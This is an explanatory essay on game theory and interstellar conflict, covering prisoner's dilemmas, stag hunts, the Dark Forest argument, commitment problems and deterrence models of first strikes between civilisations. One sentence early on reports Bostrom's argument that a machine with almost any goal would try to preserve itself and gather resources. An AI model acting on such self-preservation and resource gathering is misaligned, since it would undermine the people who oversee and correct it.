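# Game theory, cooperation norms and conflict between intelligent species

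## What does game theory claim, and what is in dispute?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general form in 1944, and military strategy was among its early uses. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle that Albert Tucker later named the prisoner's dilemma. They were working for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that hoped to apply game theory to nuclear war. Economists, political scientists and biologists now use game theory routinely. A much smaller body of work applies it to the question of whether intelligent species that have never met would cooperate, hide from each other or fight.

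That work grew out of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling was studying players who want to meet but cannot communicate, such as two people looking for each other in a city, and he gave radio searches of the sky as another example. Each side does best to pick a place, or a frequency, that the other will also find obvious. *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017) extends the idea to when and in which direction to point a telescope. The proposal to send messages as well as listen for them, which astronomers call active SETI, raised worries about who might receive them. The best-known version of that worry is the Dark Forest argument, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), that a civilisation should hide and should destroy any other it finds. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) turns Liu's plots into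 formal games of survival, deterrence and first contact. The work also draws on the debate about artificial minds, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources. If his reasoning is sound, it should also apply to a mind from another planet.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the choice an agent faces after locating another nearby (strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither) and found that their answers conflict.

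### Players, payoffs and best replies

In game theory, a player is anything that has preferences and acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses an example to show how games differ from other decisions. Someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill need only consider its weight, the slope and the force of the kick. If the target is a person, the kicker must also consider that the person may see the kick coming and respond, and that the response will depend on what the person expects the kicker to do next.

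A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by how much a player wants it. The player need not be selfish. A species that cared above all about its neighbours' welfare would have high payoffs for outcomes in which the neighbours did well. Payoffs cannot be compared between players. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out, a 4 for one player and a 4 for another do not mean equal satisfaction.

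A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others', so no player gains by changing its own choice alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may pick among their options at random with fixed probabilities. His proof does not show that the equilibrium is good for any of the players.

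In a very simple game of conflict, two players each choose once between holding back and attacking, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs and applies equally to the other.

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R | S |
| Attack | T | P |

R is the reward for peace, and T is the temptation to attack a player that holds back. S is the sucker's payoff for holding back while the other attacks, and P is the punishment both suffer when both attack. These definitions don't settle which payoff is largest, and the game's predictions depend on that.

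### One comparison, two games

If T > R > P > S, a player does better by attacking whether the other holds back (T instead of R) or attacks (P instead of S). Both players therefore attack, and each gets P when both could have had R. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium. (In Tucker's story, a prosecutor tempts two partners in crime to confess against each other.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion. This matters a good deal for strangers in space, because attacking remains a player's best choice even if it knows nothing about the other's wishes, history or biology.

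Now let peace be the best outcome, so that R exceeds both T and P, while P still exceeds S. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, and attack is still the best reply to attack. This is an assurance game, which many writers call a stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a typical version, each hunter gets 4 if they hunt stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the partner does. There is one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare, though both hunters prefer the first.

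With these numbers, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner's probability of joining in is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what its partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. Game theorists call hare hunting risk-dominant because it is the better choice under that assumption. In the letters of the table, attack is risk-dominant in an assurance game when T + P is greater than R + S.

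The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game can look identical from outside, since rational players may attack in both. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would rather attack a peaceful neighbour than live beside it, so T exceeds R and no amount of trust helps in a single encounter. A player in the assurance game prefers peace and has reason to attack only if it fears the other. The assurance game is also harder to analyse, because risk dominance depends on the sizes of the payoffs, while their order is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma. It is easier to guess that an unknown species dreads annihilation than to guess how much.

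### What the theory leaves open

A game with one equilibrium yields a definite prediction. In the assurance game, mutual restraint and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, so the payoffs alone do not determine which will occur. The problem of what leads players to expect the same equilibrium is called equilibrium selection. Schelling's answer was the focal point, an option that stands out to everyone because of a name, a custom or a shared past. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little systematic work on what makes an option stand out, because that depends on the players' cultural and personal backgrounds, and mainstream game theory has never built it into the formal structure. Two species with no common past have less shared background to draw on than two people in a city. They do share the same physics, which is why SETI researchers look to astrophysically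 significant frequencies.

Hunters who can talk beforehand might reassure each other that the stag is a safe choice, even if neither can make a binding promise. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) doubt that civilisations could do the same. They argue that words get their meaning from use in a shared context, so civilisations that only exchanged signals between stars would not understand each other, and fear may then push both to the risk-dominant choice.

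The table describes a one-shot game, in which the players meet once. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can respond to an earlier attack. If everybody knows which round is the last, the theory predicts attack in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. Attack is best in the final round whatever happened earlier, so restraint in the round before brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With no known end, lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium among players who care enough about the future, but so can many other patterns of play. All of these results assume a next round, and a first strike that destroyed its target would leave none with that target.

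Under incomplete information, players do not know one another's payoffs and must work with probabilities. A civilisation that detects a neighbour may be unable to tell whether the neighbour prefers peace (R above T) or conquest (T above R), and its own best choice may depend on how likely it thinks each is. Game theory shows how to use these probabilities but cannot provide them. It may also be unclear who the players are, although ten of the sixteen treatments that Dam examined assume this is known.

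Two papers with an author in common reach different conclusions from the same theorems because they make different assumptions about who the players are and what each can expect of the others. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) concluded that contact between two civilisations might end in mutual destruction. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argued that seeing one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist unseen, and that some mechanism keeps civilisations from attacking. If each side then thinks the other unlikely to attack, neither has to strike out of fear.

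### Two questions, and three senses of "universal"

Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether game theory holds for any intelligent species, including species that evolved under quite different conditions or were built. The second is whether a civilisation's norms change what game theory predicts if that civilisation is powerful enough, or early enough, to shape the expectations or payoffs of the others. Norms are rules of conduct that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow them and often to enforce them.

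The claim that game theory is universal can mean different things. If it means that the theorems are true everywhere, it is safe. Attack is the best reply for anything whose payoffs run T > R > P > S, and because this follows from the mathematics, it holds on any planet. Many theorists choose their definitions to secure this generality. Following the economist Paul Samuelson, they define "utility" as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable, so that the theory covers "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. No observation could refute such a theory, which fits the game theorist Reinhard Selten's remark that "Game theory is for proving theorems, not for playing games." Observation could only show that the theory is of little help with some particular creature.

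A bolder claim is that the theory predicts what any species will do, and some of its successes do involve other animals. *A Beautiful Math* (Siegfried 2006) describes a 1979 experiment in which the biologist David Harper had friends throw bread to 33 mallards on a Cambridge pond, every five seconds at one spot and every ten seconds at another. At the Nash equilibrium, two thirds of the ducks gather at the faster spot, and the ducks split almost exactly that way within about a minute. The prediction can evidently hold even when the players are not human and do no calculating. But Harper had set up the game himself, so he knew how often the bread fell, and he could safely assume that ducks want bread. With an unknown species, somebody has to guess the players, their options and their payoffs. If a prediction then fails, the fault may lie in the theory, in the choice of game, or in the account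 of how the game corresponds to the world. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether anyone could refute game theory even in principle.

Or they may mean that the theory gives any species good advice. The prisoner's dilemma complicates this claim, because two players who follow the advice each get P, which is less than the R they would each get if both ignored it. Whether the advice is good therefore depends on whether it is meant for one player or for both. In the assurance game, two proposed principles of rational choice can give different advice. If a hare in the stag hunt is worth 1 instead of 3, a hunter that treats its partner's choices as equally likely should go for the stag, which brings 2 on average against 1 for the hare. A hunter that looks only at the worst possible outcome should take the hare, which guarantees 1, while the stag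 may bring 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma finds the cautious principle better suited to pure contests, where one side's loss is the other's gain, than to hunts in which a partner may be glad to see the other do well. But the mathematics of equilibrium does not determine which principle applies, so the modeller has to decide what kind of rationality to attribute to the players.

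### The main positions

On one view, the same strategic logic applies to every species that survives. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, grants that nobody can know an alien civilisation's ultimate goals, but argues that it must survive and control resources to pursue them, and that the most troublesome threats to it would come from other civilisations. Even a backward neighbour could be dangerous, because its technology might advance explosively in the time a signal takes to travel between stars. Lane concludes that an advanced civilisation would hide and would probably act first against any threat. He uses human behaviour only to check these conclusions, not to derive them. His argument doesn't require every civilisation to accept it. If even one in the galaxy came to believe this "Dark Forest" argument, the others would be in danger whether they believed it or not. *The Search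 for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, is similarly confident, stating that game theory "tells us" an advanced civilisation does best to remain undetected. That claim relies on an assumption about how heavily the prospect of annihilation weighs.

Critics reply that such conclusions reflect human conditioning, even if the mathematics is correct. Liu's characters reason from the axioms that survival is every civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays constant. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, reads this as an interstellar version of neorealism, a school of thought about relations between human states. Neorealists also assume that survival is the highest need and that others' intentions are always uncertain, and they treat states as interchangeable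 whatever their internal order or morals. Zhang describes these assumptions as only supposedly self-evident. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* adds that it is probably impossible to predict what would be rational for extraterrestrials without knowing their appetite for risk, and that a civilisation may be many institutions with different aims rather than a single actor.

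Others accept the logic and hold that norms decide the outcome. Their model is Thomas Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651) that two people who would both gain from cooperating may each strike first for fear that the other will, and that a ruler who punishes every broken promise can free them from that fear. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, cooperation can become "the expected norm" once everyone knows that most others face the same penalties. By this argument, a dominant civilisation could affect the outcome in two ways. If it reliably punished attacks on peaceful neighbours, it would lower T, the payoff for such an attack, and a prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game once T fell below R, the payoff for mutual restraint. If the game was already an assurance game, the dominant civilisation could leave the payoffs unchanged and give the others good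 reason to expect restraint, which would make restraint their best reply.

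## Why might two civilisations that both want peace attack each other?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and may also fear that the other will shoot out of the same fear, so either might fire in what he believes is self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. His subject was nuclear war, but the same reasoning gives the strongest case for expecting conflict between civilisations, because it applies even if neither is greedy or cruel.

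### How much fear is enough

Take an assurance game with these payoffs for one civilisation, and let the other's be the same:

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | −20 |
| Attack | 8 | 2 |

Let r be the probability that the other civilisation attacks. A civilisation that holds back has an expected payoff of 10(1 − r) − 20r = 10 − 30r, and one that attacks has an expected payoff of 8(1 − r) + 2r = 8 − 6r. The two are equal when r is 1/12. Even a civilisation that prefers peace to an easy victory should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 8 per cent.

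The threshold is so low because one mistake is much worse than the other. Attacking a neighbour that would have held back lowers a civilisation's payoff by 2 (8 instead of 10), while trusting a neighbour that attacks lowers it by 22 (−20 instead of 2). The threshold is the loss from a needless attack divided by the sum of both losses, which is 2/24, or (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)] in the letters of the earlier table. Attack is risk-dominant whenever this fraction is below one half, since attack is then the better choice if the neighbour is equally likely to attack or hold back (here it brings 5 on average, against −5 for restraint). The threshold depends heavily on S, the payoff for holding back and being attacked. If S were −200 instead of −20, the threshold would fall to 1 in 102. If good defences raised S to 0, it would rise to one half, and attack would no longer be risk-dominant.

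Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium of this game, and both sides know that it is the better one. But two civilisations that both prefer peace may still go to war, each attacking for fear that the other will. Writers on conflict call this a Hobbesian trap. A few aggressors can set it off. If 5 per cent of civilisations attack everyone they meet and the rest have the payoffs above, the risk is below the threshold and the peaceful majority can hold back. But if one peaceful civilisation in ten is more nervous and attacks once the risk exceeds 4 per cent, all of these nervous civilisations will attack. This raises the chance of meeting an attacker to 14.5 per cent, and at that level the remaining peaceful civilisations should attack too, even though 95 per cent of the population wanted peace.

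### Whether talking would help

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think that two civilisations could not talk to each other, which would be the obvious remedy. Dam describes their argument as starting with a model of the Cold War, in which the two superpowers are the players and war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, and then extending the game to first contact in words, without a new set of payoffs. They argue that the problem of translation makes first contact worse than the Cold War. They accept that a person can learn a language from nothing, which philosophers call radical translation, but only by dealing with its speakers and watching what they do as they speak. The philosopher W. V. Quine's example was a linguist who hears the same word whenever a rabbit runs past. The recipients of a message from another star could not watch its senders in this way, and they might wait centuries for the answer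 to a question about it.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that spreading knowledge of another civilisation's location would be dangerous. They also say that attacking first is humanity's risk-dominant strategy, but that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to do so.

Their assumption about information is plausible, since two civilisations that shared arithmetic and the spectrum of hydrogen would still be a long way from a word for "truce". But the trap may not depend on it. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that a declaration can be understood and still be worthless. With the payoffs above, a civilisation that has decided to attack gets 8 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other attacks as well. It therefore has good reason to declare peace first. So does a civilisation that really wants peace, so the listener learns nothing from the declaration.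 In the stag hunt described earlier, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, so a hunter who means to chase hares gains nothing by lying, and a common language could help a good deal. The difference is whether an attacker does better against an unprepared target, which depends on weapons and would not change if the two sides shared a language.

### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

War can also break out between civilisations that understand each other perfectly. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because fighting destroys things both sides value, some peaceful division should leave both better off than a war would. One of his explanations for why they may fight anyway is the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment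 Problem* (2006), traced several kinds of war to this problem and identified large, rapid shifts of power as the danger.

Suppose an older and a younger civilisation dispute a resource that yields 100 in each of two periods. If they fight, each loses 5 and the winner takes the whole yield from then on. The older one would win a war today with probability 0.8, but in the second period with probability only 0.3. It can therefore expect 0.8 × 200 − 5 = 155 from fighting now. If it waits, the younger one can give it at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second period, the younger one could expect 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 from fighting and will accept no less, which leaves at most 35 for the older one. The older one attacks now because waiting would give it at most 135.

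Both would do better if the older civilisation kept 80 in each period. It would end up with 160 instead of 155, and the younger one would have 40 instead of the 35 it can expect from the war. The younger one might sincerely offer this division, but once it is strong, it (or its descendants) will gain by asking for more, and no court can stop it. If the shift in power were small enough, the older civilisation would have no reason to fight. For example, if its chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.7, it could get up to 175 by waiting. Dam's general condition for war is that power shifts within one period by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting.

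The conflict in this example comes from how fast one side's strength can grow. Neither side is uncertain about anything, and neither wants to ruin the other. This problem seems more serious between civilisations around different stars than between states, because a promise might have to hold for thousands of years.

### Liu's axioms

Liu Cixin's argument combines Schelling's fear with the commitment problem. In *The Dark Forest*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives a younger scholar two axioms, about survival and about growth in a universe of limited matter, and then adds the two ideas on which the argument mainly depends. The "chain of suspicion" is Schelling's problem of the householder and the burglar, except that the two sides cannot meet face to face. Even if both civilisations are benevolent, neither can know that the other is, or that the other knows that it is, and so on without end.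 The "technological explosion" means that a primitive civilisation could overtake its discoverer in the time a message or a fleet takes to cross between them. Even a weak civilisation may therefore be a threat that its discoverer cannot safely ignore. The conclusion in the novel is that a civilisation should strike as well as hide.

Liu also defends this picture in a postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, quoted in *Discover* magazine. He remarks that humans have destroyed kindred civilisations on their own planet without a thought, yet expect those in the sky to obey noble moral rules. This is a real inconsistency, but he is appealing to how humans have behaved, and the axioms were supposed to make such appeals unnecessary.

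### What the axioms leave out

*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) is the most careful attempt to turn the novel's argument into mathematics. Changkun Ou checked the formal steps with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. On Ou's strict reading of the survival axiom, a civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. The model represents this preference as an enormous loss, M, for extinction. It leaves out the axiom about growth and limited matter. Scarcity might make hostility more common, as Ou suggests, but the proofs do not depend on it.

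Ou shows that two civilisations could satisfy both axioms and still live in peace, so the novel's conclusion doesn't follow from the axioms alone. It needs five further conditions:

| Condition | What it concerns | How peace becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can enforce agreements between civilisations | Institutions | A third party destroys attackers often enough to make attacking as dangerous as waiting |
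| No signal shows whether a civilisation is hostile | Information | Each side can verify that the other will not strike |
| Messages travel no faster than light | Information | The two interact so often that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace |
| Technology can leap ahead within the time a message takes | Weapons | A civilisation that is harmless now will still be harmless when its answer arrives |
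| Striking first can improve the attacker's chance of survival | Weapons | Defences stop nearly every strike |

How much the condition about the speed of light matters depends on how patient a civilisation is. Suppose that in each round of contact a civilisation scores 3 for mutual restraint, 5 for striking a peaceful neighbour and 1 for mutual attack. By Ou's formula, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep the peace if a civilisation's yearly discount rate, multiplied by the round-trip time of a signal in years, is at most the natural logarithm of (5 − 1)/(5 − 3), or about 0.69. A civilisation that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year could keep such a peace with neighbours up to about 35 light years away. At a hundredth of that rate, the distance is about 3,500 light years. This assumes that the victim of a strike survives to retaliate.

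Ou then combines two dangers in one number. Let p be the probability that the other civilisation is hostile now, and γ the probability that a civilisation which is not hostile becomes a lethal threat before anyone can check. The base threat is π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ). If both p and γ are 5 per cent, π is just under 10 per cent. Ou acknowledges that counting γ in this way assumes a civilisation able to destroy another will also be willing to. Neither of Liu's axioms contains this assumption about minds.

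### When striking is the safer choice

The chain of suspicion is supposed to turn a small base threat into near certainty. Ou writes it as a sequence of estimates of the chance that the other civilisation will strike. The first estimate is the base threat, π. Each later estimate is π + (1 − π)F(r), where r is the previous estimate and F(r) is the share of peaceful civilisations that would strike if they believed the risk to be r. In the first version of the derivation, published in April 2026, Ou set F(r) equal to r, so that a 10 per cent risk makes 10 per cent of peaceful civilisations strike. The estimates then climb towards 1 from any starting point above zero. With a base threat of 10 per cent, they pass 90 per cent after 21 rounds of reasoning. Ou withdrew this step in September because it assumes that some peaceful civilisations will strike even when they think the risk is tiny. If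 all peaceful civilisations start to strike at the same threshold of risk, the estimate stays at π when π is below that threshold and jumps to 1 when π is above it.

So everything turns on where the threshold lies. Let q stand for the chance that a strike works, which Ou takes to be equal for the two civilisations, and K for the cost of making one. A civilisation that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is rqM. If it attacks instead, it is safe with probability q. With probability 1 − q the strike fails and reveals where it came from, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success, which gives an expected loss of (1 − q)qM + K. Attacking is better when r exceeds

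r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

When extinction is far worse than launching a strike, the last term is close to zero and the threshold is about 1 − q, the chance that a strike fails. A civilisation whose weapons work nine times in ten should therefore attack once it puts the danger above 10 per cent, while one whose weapons work one time in five should wait unless the danger is above 80 per cent.

This undercuts a common argument for striking first, that if extinction is infinitely bad, even the faintest suspicion justifies an attack. The argument holds in the numerical game at the start of this section, where an attacker never risks its own destruction and a larger disaster lowers the threshold without limit. In Ou's model, a failed attack can also be fatal, so both attacking and waiting risk extinction. Increasing M therefore cannot push the threshold below 1 − q, and whether fear of extinction leads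 to war depends on how reliable the weapons are.

In the formula, the loss from attacking does not depend on r, because Ou assumes that a successful strike destroys the target before the target can launch its own. This cannot be true for both sides when both decide to strike. If each had an even chance of being first in that case, the threshold for weapons with q = 0.9 would rise from about 0.10 to about 0.18, which would weaken the case for pre-emption but not remove it. The case would also be weaker if strikes launched from both ends could pass each other in flight, because destroying the enemy would not save the attacker from a weapon already on its way.

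In Ou's model, the outcome for two civilisations that have found each other depends partly on q, the probability that a strike succeeds. For example, if the base threat π is 10 per cent and strikes use few resources, mutual attack is the only equilibrium when q is above 0.9. Below 0.9, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and it is better for both civilisations. Attack is still risk-dominant if q is above (1 − π)/2, which is 0.45 here. Below 0.45, restraint is risk-dominant.

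Ou thinks risk dominance matters because players might not settle on the better equilibrium, and bases this on a theorem that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published in 1993. Suppose each side can only estimate q, with a small error. Whatever it expects the other to do, it strikes if its estimate is high enough and waits if its estimate is low enough. Somewhere in between is a threshold at which it switches. A civilisation whose estimate falls exactly on the threshold thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so that a non-hostile neighbour is equally likely to strike or wait. The threshold must therefore be the point at which those even odds leave it undecided, which is the boundary of risk dominance. A little uncertainty about the weapons thus leads both sides to the equilibrium they like less, provided that the weapons usually work and both sides reason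 in this way.

### Why silence needs less

Liu's advice to hide is much easier to justify than his advice to strike. Let λR be the chance that others detect a civilisation which reveals itself, and λH the chance if it hides. Let ρD be its risk of extinction once others have detected it, and ρ₀ its risk while they have not. Let B be the benefit of open contact and C the cost of hiding. Hiding is better when

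(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ₀)M > B + C.

The left side is the extra danger of being heard, and here a large enough M does make hiding the better choice. If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by one in a thousand, and detection raises the risk of extinction by one in a hundred, a civilisation should hide if extinction is more than 100,000 times as bad as the loss of contact and the burden of hiding together, which is always true under a strict survival axiom. The argument requires only a few hostile civilisations somewhere and an overwhelming concern for survival. It doesn't depend on a chain of suspicion or reliable weapons. It would fail for a species that accepted small risks for the sake of company or knowledge, as humans do when they travel.

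Ou also ran two simulations, twelve times for each setting. In one, a hundred civilisations inherit their habits from survivors. When a tenth were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the share that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to at most 5 per cent in every run. The share inclined to strike also fell, to at most 2 per cent, although the formula makes attack risk-dominant at those settings. Striking declined because detection was rarely mutual. Most of the civilisations that a striker destroyed had never noticed it and were no danger to it, while its failed strikes provoked retaliation. The standard game begins with two civilisations that have each located the other, which may be unusual.

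In the other simulation, civilisations grew, learned from what they saw and decided by Ou's formulas. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68 per cent of the neighbours they found that were at least five times weaker, 1 per cent of their equals and none that were stronger. Removing every hostile civilisation made almost no difference to how often the others struck. Raising the attacker's loss from a strike from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent of the loss from extinction nearly put an end to strikes. When capabilities were equal and fixed, no civilisation struck first. This is closer to Fearon's and Powell's preventive war than to Schelling's burglar, because the strong attacked the weak while they would lose little by it, and equals mostly left each other alone. Ou chose the settings and describes the simulations as illustrations.

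### Guessing at intentions

Ou treats the chance of an attack as a number to compare with a threshold. In Kuusela and Roy's *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024), simulated civilisations estimate that chance by modelling one another. Each civilisation's technology grows along an S-shaped curve and determines how far it can see and strike. At each step one civilisation, chosen at random, may attack, hide or do nothing. A civilisation that is destroyed receives a payoff of −1. Attacking another has a separate payoff, which Kuusela and Roy interpret mainly as a moral penalty. They call a civilisation selfish if this payoff is zero and weakly universalist if it is −0.1, meaning that it minds destroying another a tenth as much as being destroyed itself.

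When attacking brought a reward, about half of all actions were attacks, typically by a strong civilisation that repeatedly struck a weak one. When attacking brought neither reward nor cost, about a quarter of actions were attacks. With even a modest moral cost, attacks became rare. Other experiments involved a strong civilisation that expected a weaker one to overtake it. A selfish civilisation always attacked. A weakly universalist one attacked more often the surer it was of being overtaken if it assumed that its neighbour acted at random, since a random neighbour with superior weapons is dangerous. If it instead treated the neighbour as a rational agent with the same weakly universalist values, it never attacked, because it expected the neighbour to have nothing to gain by attacking after overtaking it.

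Kuusela and Roy then made each side think there was an even chance that the other was selfish. The strong civilisation now attacked in up to 23 per cent of runs when it expected to be overtaken, but the confidence intervals are almost 25 percentage points either way, so this is weak evidence that it would attack at all. The change in the weaker civilisation is much clearer, as it hid in roughly 30 to 50 per cent of runs, compared with at most 8 per cent when each side knew whether the other was selfish. The result is also less simple than the paper's title, because thinking harder about the neighbour removed the reason to attack only when each side knew the other's intentions.

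The pre-emptive attacks in that last experiment result from a lack of information combined with very effective weapons. Kuusela and Roy assume that everyone knows where everyone else is, that strikes arrive at once and that the stronger side always destroys the weaker completely. A civilisation that attacks a weaker one therefore risks neither failure nor revenge by survivors. In Ou's terms, q is 1 against a weaker target, the value most favourable to striking first.

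### Cheap strikes and useful victims

Kwan Hong Tan's two-party model (2026) yields an even simpler rule. The model is a Bayesian game, in which players hold probabilities about each other and revise them as evidence comes in. Dam reports that a civilisation in this model that has received a signal strikes first if and only if μ is at least C/D. The form of the rule suggests that μ is its belief that the sender is hostile, C is what it would lose by striking, and D is the loss that a strike would prevent. If so, when C is a thousandth of D, a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to make a strike worthwhile. Unlike Ou's threshold, this one has no minimum above zero. In both models, doubt about the other's intentions creates the motive to attack, but the models differ in how they treat weapons, particularly in how much an attacker stands to lose if its strike fails. Tan also calls an effective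 first strike a necessary component of the Dark Forest. If so, defences that reliably absorbed an attack would end the problem even if neither side learned anything about the other's intentions.

Navarro and Pereau reach some of the starkest conclusions, and they build more of the hostility into the payoffs. In their survival game, a civilisation that reveals its position invites destruction, either by the other player or by somebody unknown. Hiding is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. This result follows directly from the assumption that exposure invites destruction. The game does not explain why the destroyers attack, or what they might risk by attacking if others were watching.

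Navarro and Pereau's "world-killer" game does give the destroyers a motive. Many civilisations discover the same planet, and each can attack it anonymously. This is a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone gains if somebody acts but each would rather somebody else did. Let v be what each civilisation gains from the planet's destruction and c what it loses by launching. In the equilibrium where all launch with the same probability, each civilisation faces a chance of c/v that nobody else launches, which makes it indifferent between launching and waiting. As the number of civilisations grows, each relies more on the others, and the chance that at least one launches falls towards 1 − c/v. If c is a tenth of v, the planet's chance of destruction is 99 per cent with two potential attackers and close to 90 per cent with very many. Navarro and Pereau say that a world-killer will always emerge, which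 is a somewhat stronger claim than this formula supports.

The key assumption is that v is positive, so every civilisation is better off with the planet gone. If v stands for relief from a possible future threat, it depends on an estimate of how likely the planet is to become dangerous, and Ou's and Tan's models show how much that estimate affects the outcome. If v stands for something the attackers simply want, they prefer conquest to peace, and a Hobbesian trap doesn't explain their attack.

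## Does the case for striking first survive if others may be watching?

A civilisation that has found one neighbour cannot know that it has found them all. If it attacks that neighbour, another civilisation that it has not detected may see the strike and respond, so even a perfectly successful attack could be fatal to the attacker. Most arguments for striking first leave out this risk because they assume that only two civilisations are involved. In those arguments, the attacker may miss and the target may hit back, but the danger ends once the target is dead.

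Adding a witness to the two-party model in *Dark Forest Theory* shows roughly how much this matters. In that model, the threshold for attacking was about 10 per cent when strikes used few resources and worked nine times in ten. Suppose that any strike, successful or not, carries a probability u that a witness destroys the attacker. If u is 5 per cent, the threshold rises to about 15 per cent, and if u is 20 per cent, to about 30 per cent. For weapons that never fail, the threshold rises from zero to u, so a civilisation should attack only if its neighbour is more likely to attack it than a witness is to punish it.

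More possible witnesses make u larger. If each of fifty unobserved parties independently has a 2 per cent chance of destroying an attacker, the chance that at least one of them does so is 64 per cent. Ou also proves, for a simple model of this kind, that an attacker's payoff falls as the number of parties who might see the strike grows.

### Korhonen's deterrence argument

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, drew on the history of nuclear strategy to argue that a preventive attack on another civilisation would be a reckless gamble. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The group's reasoning was similar to Liu's, that a rival that is weak now may be deadly later. Moral and political objections counted against the plan, but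 Korhonen thinks fear of retaliation was a major reason why no state has ever carried out such an attack.

His formula for an interstellar attacker's chance of being punished is

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no others).

To escape punishment, the attacker must have correctly identified everything it needs to hit, its weapons must hit those targets hard enough, the victim must permanently lose the ability to retaliate, and no other civilisation can be both able and willing to attack the attacker. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of these four conditions, its probability of escaping punishment is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, which leaves an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment. At 90 per cent for each, the chance of punishment is 34 per cent.

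Korhonen gives reasons to doubt that an attacker could be even this sure. A million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy would be about 200 light years apart on average. An attacker's information about its target would then be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived, and the target might have built distant habitats or sent out colony ships by then. A few survivors could be enough to undo the attack. A population of five thousand growing by 1 per cent a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives 700 years, which would require growth of 2 per cent.) The survivors would not need a large arsenal to take revenge, since a one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half that of all the nuclear weapons on Earth.

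The farther apart civilisations are, the more time the victim has to spread out before the weapons arrive, but when they are closer together, more of them can see what happened. The most likely witnesses may be colonies of the victim or even of the attacker, because intelligent life may be rare and its offshoots would probably keep in touch. An advanced civilisation worried about aggressors could also set up a primitive-looking decoy and destroy whoever attacked it.

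How much this would deter an attacker depends on probabilities that Korhonen assumes rather than estimates. With 99 per cent certainty about each factor, the chance of punishment is only about 4 per cent. Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, although an attacker with poor information about its target would probably misjudge several at once. The attacker must also compare the 18.5 per cent risk of punishment with the risk of leaving its neighbour alone. Even if punishment meant extinction, a civilisation that saw a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed by its neighbour would still do better to strike.

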